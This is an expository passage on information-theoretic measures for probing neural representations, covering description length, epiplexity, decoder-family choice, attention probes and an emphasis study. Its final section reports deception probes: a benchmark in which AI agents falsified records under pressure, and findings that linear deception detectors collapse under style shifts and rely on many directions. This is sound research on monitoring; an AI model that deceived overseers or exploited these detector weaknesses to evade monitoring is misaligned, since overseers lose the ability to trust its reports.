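Both evidence and description length depend on how many examples the researcher happens to have. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, propose fixing a target loss ε instead. Let L(n) be the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on n examples. Their two measures are

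$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\, L(n) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \varepsilon\mathrm{SC} = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Surplus description length (SDL) is the total loss above a target loss ε that a probe incurs before reaching the target. The ε sample complexity (εSC) is the number of examples the probe needs to reach it.

They tested both measures on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo and a target of 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits. The code lengths and the surplus are in nats:

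| ELMo layer | Code length, 461 examples | Code length, 474,838 examples | Surplus above target | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 885 | 92,403 | over 40,883 | over 474,838 |
| First | 1,009 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| Second | 1,018 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

Description length ranks the context-free vectors first with 461 examples and last with the full dataset. The two new measures give no ranking at 461 examples because no probe has reached the target. They show only that each layer needs more data, which is more useful than a premature ranking. A similar reversal occurred with handwritten digits, where an autoencoder's vectors gave the lowest loss with 60 examples and the highest with 31,936.

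Pimentel and Cotterell object that surplus description length grows without limit as the dataset grows. This is true if the target is the lowest possible loss. For example, an agent estimating a single unknown probability has an excess loss of roughly 0.72/n bits after n examples, so its total excess loss grows like ½ log₂ n. Going from a thousand examples to a million adds about 5 bits. The objection does not apply if the target is slightly above the minimum, because the total stops growing once the probe reaches the target. Whitney and colleagues recommend such a target in practice. One way to set it is to train a large model on the raw data and use its validation loss.

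### Rankings that disagree

The measures differ mainly in what the researcher has to fix in advance:

| Measure | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V-information | Family of decoders | Information the best decoder extracts |
| Bayesian mutual information | Decoders, prior, sample size | Information about the next label |
| Model evidence | Family of priors, dataset | Probability of all the labels |
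| Description length | Probe, training method, dataset | Total cost of the labels |
| Surplus and sample complexity | Probe, training method, target loss | Cost of reaching the target |

In an example from Whitney and colleagues, the input is a string of random bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of the bits in some fixed, unknown subset are 1. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a noisy copy of the label. Suppose the string has 20 bits and the noisy copy is wrong 10% of the time.

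An agent that has the noisy copy and knows the error rate has a loss of 0.469 bits per example and never improves. An agent with the raw string starts with all 2²⁰ subsets equally likely. Each labelled string gives an equation for the subset. The agent's loss on the label is zero if the equation follows from earlier ones and one bit if it doesn't. Twenty independent equations identify the subset, so the agent's total loss is 20 bits, and it makes no errors after that.

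| Measure | Noisy label | Raw string | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mutual information after 10 examples | 0.531 bits | 0.001 bits | Noisy label |
| Bayesian mutual information after 30 examples | 0.531 bits | over 0.999 bits | Raw string |
| Negative log evidence, 30 examples | 14.1 bits | 20.0 bits | Noisy label |
| Negative log evidence, 100 examples | 46.9 bits | 20.0 bits | Raw string |
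| Examples needed for a loss of 0.5 bits | 0 | 20 | Noisy label |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 bits | never reached | 23 | Raw string |

After 30 examples, Bayesian mutual information and evidence rank the raw string and the noisy label differently. The raw string scores higher on Bayesian mutual information because the agent can now use it to predict almost every new label. The noisy label still scores higher on evidence, which includes the agent's prediction losses while it was learning. The raw string overtakes it on evidence only after about 43 examples. Neither ranking is wrong, but Bayesian mutual information is the better guide for someone who already has the 30 labels and wants to predict new ones.

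Fixing a target loss still leaves some arbitrariness, since the ranking changes between targets of 0.5 and 0.1 bits. But a target is easier to justify than a sample size, because an application often determines how much error is acceptable.

### Observers with limited computing time

More recent work limits the observer's computing time instead of its data. Finzi and colleagues ask how much structure an observer can learn from a dataset X if its model must run within a time limit T. From all programs P that meet the limit, they choose the one that minimizes

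$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(X)\right],$$

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the chosen program is the dataset's **epiplexity**, and the expected code length that remains is its time-bounded entropy. A conditional version covers the prediction of labels from inputs.

Cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly change according to a simple rule, illustrate the difference between entropy and epiplexity. Given the random starting state of a row of 64 cells, language models had to predict its state 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models learned quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, which gave high epiplexity and moderate entropy. V-information would distinguish rule 15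 from rule 30, but it measures only how well the best model predicts, not how much that model had to learn.

The order of the data also affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but led the models to learn more structure. This difference disappeared when the models were trained with little compute.

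Their simpler estimate of epiplexity, which they acknowledge is heuristic, is the area under the training loss curve above the final loss. This is nearly the surplus description length of Whitney and colleagues, with the final loss as the target. The more rigorous estimate is computed by training a student model on data from a teacher model and adding up the KL divergences between them, which is typically two to ten times slower.

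For the two codes for 10,000 words, the loss-curve estimate of epiplexity is 10,000 bits for the one-hot code, one for each word, and 4.3 bits for the label code. With enough data, the final loss is zero for both. Lower epiplexity is better for a probe when the final losses are equal, whereas Finzi and colleagues look for high epiplexity when they choose training data. The 10,000-bit result also shows a weakness of the estimate, which treats a long list of arbitrary labels as structure, just as it would a complicated rule.

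Epiplexity improves on V-information by counting the length of the decoder, so building the key into a decryption program increases |P|. But the definition still selects the best program however hard it would be to find, and with enough messages encrypted under one key, the key's added length becomes negligible. Finzi and colleagues mention the option of allowing only models that a given training procedure can reach, which would be closer to what a probing experiment measures.

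## Which decoder should define what a probe measures

Limiting the data or the computing time doesn't determine which decoders to consider. The choice of decoder family V can change a result by several bits, so it needs a reason. Researchers have used the largest family they can train, a simple family based on a hypothesis about the encoding, a copy of the network component that receives the representation, or the family that someone will later apply to the representation.

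### The largest trainable family

Any limit on the decoder can hide information that is present. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued for the strongest probe for this reason, and they were right for some purposes. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) match the probe's design to the research goal and recommend an unrestricted decoder when the only question is whether a property can be predicted at all, as in predicting clinical disorders from brain data. A diagnosis can be useful even if nobody knows how the brain encodes the disorder.

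The main objection to an unlimited decoder is that it gives every injective layer the same score. Neuroscientists know a version of this problem as "decoding from the retina". A strong enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that doesn't mean the retina recognizes objects.

Large families are also hard to train well. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, split a probe's measured loss L into four parts:

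$$
\begin{aligned}
L = H(Y \mid R) &+ \left[H_V(Y \mid R) - H(Y \mid R)\right] \\
&+ \left[H_q(Y \mid R) - H_V(Y \mid R)\right] + \left[L - H_q(Y \mid R)\right].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first bracket is the loss added by restricting the decoder to V, the second is the loss added by imperfect training, and the third is sampling error. Suppose H(Y | R) is 0.2 bits. A linear probe might reach 0.52 bits when the best linear decoder would reach 0.50, so nearly all of its excess loss comes from the restriction. A huge network might also reach 0.52 bits when the best decoder in its family would reach 0.20, so all of its excess loss comes from imperfect training. The two scores are equal, but only the linear probe's is very informative about the form of the representation. Pimentel and colleagues expect the training error to dominate if V is as large as the whole of BERT.

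### A simple family as a hypothesis

Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about the encoding. They say that researchers should choose it for "theory-external reasons", since the theory of V-information gives no reason to prefer one family over another, and they deliberately avoid naming a correct one.

Under this approach, a simple V makes a positive result more interesting, because a highly non-linear network need not represent a property in a way that a linear classifier can read. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) tested a more specific hypothesis, that after a linear transformation of the word vectors, the squared distances between them match the distances between words in the sentence's syntax tree. Later researchers proposed other geometries that may fit better, so hypotheses of this kind can be tested against one another.

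Some hypotheses call for a probe that predicts activations from features instead of the reverse. Ivanova and colleagues suggest this approach for finding out whether a layer mainly represents sounds or syntax, because both sets of features might be easy to decode even if one explains far more of the variation in the activations.

But the network may not use the form that is simple for a researcher. Neuroscientists have defended linear decoders as a model of what the next brain region can read, but Ivanova and colleagues argue that most transformations between a language model's layers are non-linear. A failed linear probe therefore rules out only a linear encoding. Alain and Bengio found that classes became more linearly separable in deeper layers of their image classifier, and attributed this to the last layer, which has to separate the classes linearly. That is a good reason to use linear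 probes near the output, but a weaker one in the middle of a network.

### A copy of the component that receives the representation

Pimentel and colleagues generalize that reason into the architectural bottleneck principle. To estimate how much information a component could extract, a researcher should give the probe the same architecture as the component. This means using a linear probe for a final layer that consists of a linear map and a softmax, and a different probe for components with other architectures.

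They applied the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that receive several words' vectors at once. For words i and j, a head computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = (Kr_i)^\top (Qr_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}},$$

where K and Q are matrices and the weights w determine how the head mixes information between words. The probe has the same form, but its K and Q start from random values and training adjusts them to predict the sentence's syntax tree. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its edges, divided by the sum of those products over all possible trees. If a sentence had only two possible trees, with products of 0.3 and 0.1, the first would have a probability of 0.75.

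A deep parser, the best of 50, provided an estimate of 31.2 bits for the total information about an English sentence's tree. The attention probe extracted most of it:

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

A probe that had to use the same matrix for K and Q, as in earlier structural probes, extracted at most 23 bits. The attention probe could not extract most of the information from an untrained transformer, so training must have put that information into a form that an attention head can use.

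The percentages are approximate because the parser may have missed information and each kind of probe had its own estimate of the uncertainty about the tree without the vectors.

The bigger problem is that a component's architecture shows only what it could compute. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced the trained probe with BERT's actual attention weights, no head's weights closely resembled syntax trees. Syntax might be spread across several heads, or a head might use syntax without copying the tree. Pimentel and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper bound on what the component uses and leave open how loose it is. The bound also applies to a single head, so several heads together could extract more.

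### The family that a later user will apply

Sometimes the relevant decoder is the one a person will use with the representation to perform a task. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a game. Alice announces a task and a family V of classifiers. Bob trains an encoder for her, and she then fits a classifier from V to a limited set of examples.

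Bob wants the representation to have as much V-information about the labels as possible, so that a good classifier exists in V. He also wants to stop Alice from choosing a classifier that fits her examples but fails on new ones. His encoder therefore minimizes

$$-I_V(R \to Y) + \beta\, I_V(R \to N),$$

where N stands for arbitrary labels within a class and β sets the balance. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, one classifier in V learns to do so, while others try to divide the cats, or the dogs, into arbitrary groups. Training changes the encoder to help the first classifier and hinder the rest. Dubois and colleagues prove that if the inputs determine the labels and Bob finds an ideal representation, every classifier that minimizes Alice's training loss also has the lowest achievable loss on new data.

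The first experiment, on photographs from the CIFAR100 dataset, tested which family of classifiers Bob should use to make the labels decodable. Alice did best when Bob trained the encoder for classifiers as wide as hers, and worst when he trained it for much wider ones.

They then varied the family Bob used to hide the arbitrary labels, this time with ten classes of photographs. The table gives Alice's loss on new images, presumably in nats. For the worst case, they searched for a classifier that fitted the training data but did as badly as possible on the test data.

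| How Bob trained the encoder | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Dropout, a standard regularizer | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Smaller family than Alice's | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Alice's family | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Larger family than Alice's | 1.94 | 1.74 |

The advantage over the smaller family is clear, but the advantage over the larger one is less certain because its results varied a lot across the five runs. The experiment also left out the usual aids to generalization, and in ordinary training the method did slightly worse than dropout.

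Matching the decoder family exactly to the network's later layers mattered less in another test. Dubois and colleagues measured how well the later layers' family could learn arbitrary labels from a hidden representation in 562 image classifiers. This measure's rank correlation with the gap between training and test loss was 0.50, compared with 0.51 for a larger family and 0.44 for a smaller one. The best of the established measures tested reached 0.36.

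This criterion is easy to defend when there is a known user, such as an auditor who plans to run a linear detector. But many representations have no known user, or have thousands who use different tools, so the criterion does not determine a single V. It also bases V on the user's classifier, which may have nothing in common with the computation inside the network.

### Present, usable and used

A probing result can be evidence for three different claims:

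- **Present:** R and Y are statistically dependent, so I(Y;R) is above zero.
- **Usable:** some decoder in V predicts Y better with R than without it, so I_V(R → Y) is above zero.
- **Used:** the network's later computation depends on the information about Y in R.

V-information supports the second claim, and also the first if V can match the label frequencies. It cannot establish the third, even if V copies the network's own component, because its definition includes the distribution of R and Y and the family V, but not the component's actual weights.

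For example, let R consist of two independent fair bits, a and b, and let the rest of the network be a logistic classifier. Suppose the classifier's output depends only on a in one network and only on b in another. If V is the set of all logistic classifiers, the V-information about b is one bit in both networks, even though replacing b with a new coin toss would affect only the second network's output. Matching V to the classifier's architecture therefore measures what the classifier could extract from R with some choice of weights, rather than what it uses with its actual weights.

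This also happens in trained networks. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could decode a randomly inserted property that was irrelevant to the network's task. To test whether a network uses a property, researchers intervene. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and checked whether the model's behaviour changed.

*Model stitching* comes closer to the network's own computation because it keeps trained weights. It takes the part of a second network that predicts Y from R₂, called the head h₂, and trains a map s that converts a first network's representation R₁ into a suitable input for that head. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if V contains only h₂ and its combinations with the available maps, then

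$$I_V(R_2 \to Y \mid R_1) = \max\left(0,\ \inf_s L(h_2, s(R_1)) - L(h_2, R_2)\right),$$

where L is the expected loss. If the head's loss is 0.30 bits on R₂ and 0.45 bits on the best conversion of R₁, then R₂ offers 0.15 bits that R₁ lacks. The reverse comparison can give a different answer, so the two count as functionally similar only if both differences are zero. Even then they may differ in everything irrelevant to Y.

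Stitching still does not show which information in R₂ the head relies on. Two representations can lead to the same loss through different cues.

A probe can use information in a reasoning model that the model itself may not use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, trained a nearly linear probe to predict the answer to a problem from a model's last hidden state before it wrote anything. On 10 of 16 tasks, the probe was more accurate than the model's written answers. The correctness of the written answers correlated only weakly with that initial state, which suggests that the model did not simply write down an answer it had already encoded.

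Some of the probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself, since training it also adjusted the embeddings of special input tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that the probe did no better than guessing on a randomly initialized network, but on one multiple-choice task it scored 57% with that network, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 100% on the same task with the trained network, so the network's training still made a large difference.

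### Emphasis that models encode but do not report

In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) compared what a probe can recover from a language model with what the model answers when asked. They used English audiobooks in which software had labeled each word with one of three levels of emphasis, based on its pitch, loudness and duration. The language models received only the text.

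They trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen3.8 27B, using over two million labelled words, and used separate data to choose the best layer. They also prompted the same model to label the words, giving it up to 500 labelled sentences as examples. The test set had about 90,000 words.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 58.6% |
| Prompt with 500 examples | 62.0% |
| Each word's most common label | 62.0% |
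| Linear probe on the embedding layer | 62.9% |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7% |

A probe on the embedding layer can learn little more than how often each word is emphasized. The probe on the best layer scores 3.8 points higher, which is good evidence that the model's contextual vectors contain linearly usable information about emphasis. The study reports accuracy, so this gain can't be converted exactly into bits.

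A larger family of decoders would have obscured the finding. A BiLSTM, a network that processes the whole sentence in both directions, scored 67.8% on the contextual vectors, 66.5% on the embeddings, and 66.6% on random vectors that only identified each word. The gap between contextual vectors and embeddings shrinks to 1.3 points because the BiLSTM can combine the words itself, so it depends much less on the language model having already done so.

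Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also ran a test that controlled for word identity. They took 948 words that were emphasized in some places and not in others, and measured how well each method separated the two kinds of occurrence. The AUC was 0.69 for the probe on the best layer, 0.63 for the prompted model with 500 examples and 0.52 for the probe on the embeddings. The prompted model's answers therefore reflect context, but less than the best-layer probe's predictions do.

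The probe had far more labelled data than the prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that this doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the probe is a measuring instrument and training it doesn't change the model. Their argument is convincing for comparisons between layers, where the probe and the data are the same, but less so for the comparison with prompting. The labels reflect acoustic measurements of one person's reading, and a probe can learn how those measurements divide the levels. Adjusting the model's own probabilities to fit the labels raised its accuracy only to 62.3%, so misplaced boundaries between levels are not the main cause of its errors. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the model probably describes a plausible reading of the sentence instead of the one in the recording.

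The title is a little too strong, because other prompts might elicit more. A model that fails to report emphasis may also still use the information, for example to predict the next word. The study says that "represented" means only that a linear classifier can recover the information.

### A deception probe restated

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in AI agents under pressure, includes a probe for falsification. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed a replay of what the agents had written and done. Stated in full, the probe's result is:

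- **Representation and family:** linear classifiers on the layer-27 activations of GLM-4.7-Flash.
- **Distribution:** records of Gemini agents from this benchmark, with labels for judged falsification.
- **Baseline:** chance, which is an AUC of 0.5.
- **Score:** an AUC of 0.979.

Reporting a result in bits would require the probe's cross-entropy and the loss of a constant prediction on the same examples. Beating chance also doesn't show that the activations provide any information beyond the wording of the records. A conditional probe with a text classifier's output as its baseline could test that.

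The result doesn't show that Gemini represented its own deception, since the probe never received Gemini's activations. It also doesn't show that GLM-4.7-Flash uses the information. Neither gap matters much to an auditor who only needs a detector, but the rate of false alarms does. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, so if harmless records had 20 turns each and false alarms were independent, the 2% threshold would flag about a third of them.

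A probe's high score may also fail to carry over to other text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that linear probes with an AUC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the writing style changed. Probes trained on varied styles averaged about 0.98, even on unseen styles. These probes were also linear, so V already contained a decoder that worked across styles, but training on one style had not found it. Probes also failed to transfer between domains.

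A successful linear probe also does not identify a single direction for deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe, removed the direction it used and trained another. They found about 20 informative directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. If removing just one of these directions left the model's behaviour unchanged, the model could still be using the information in the others.
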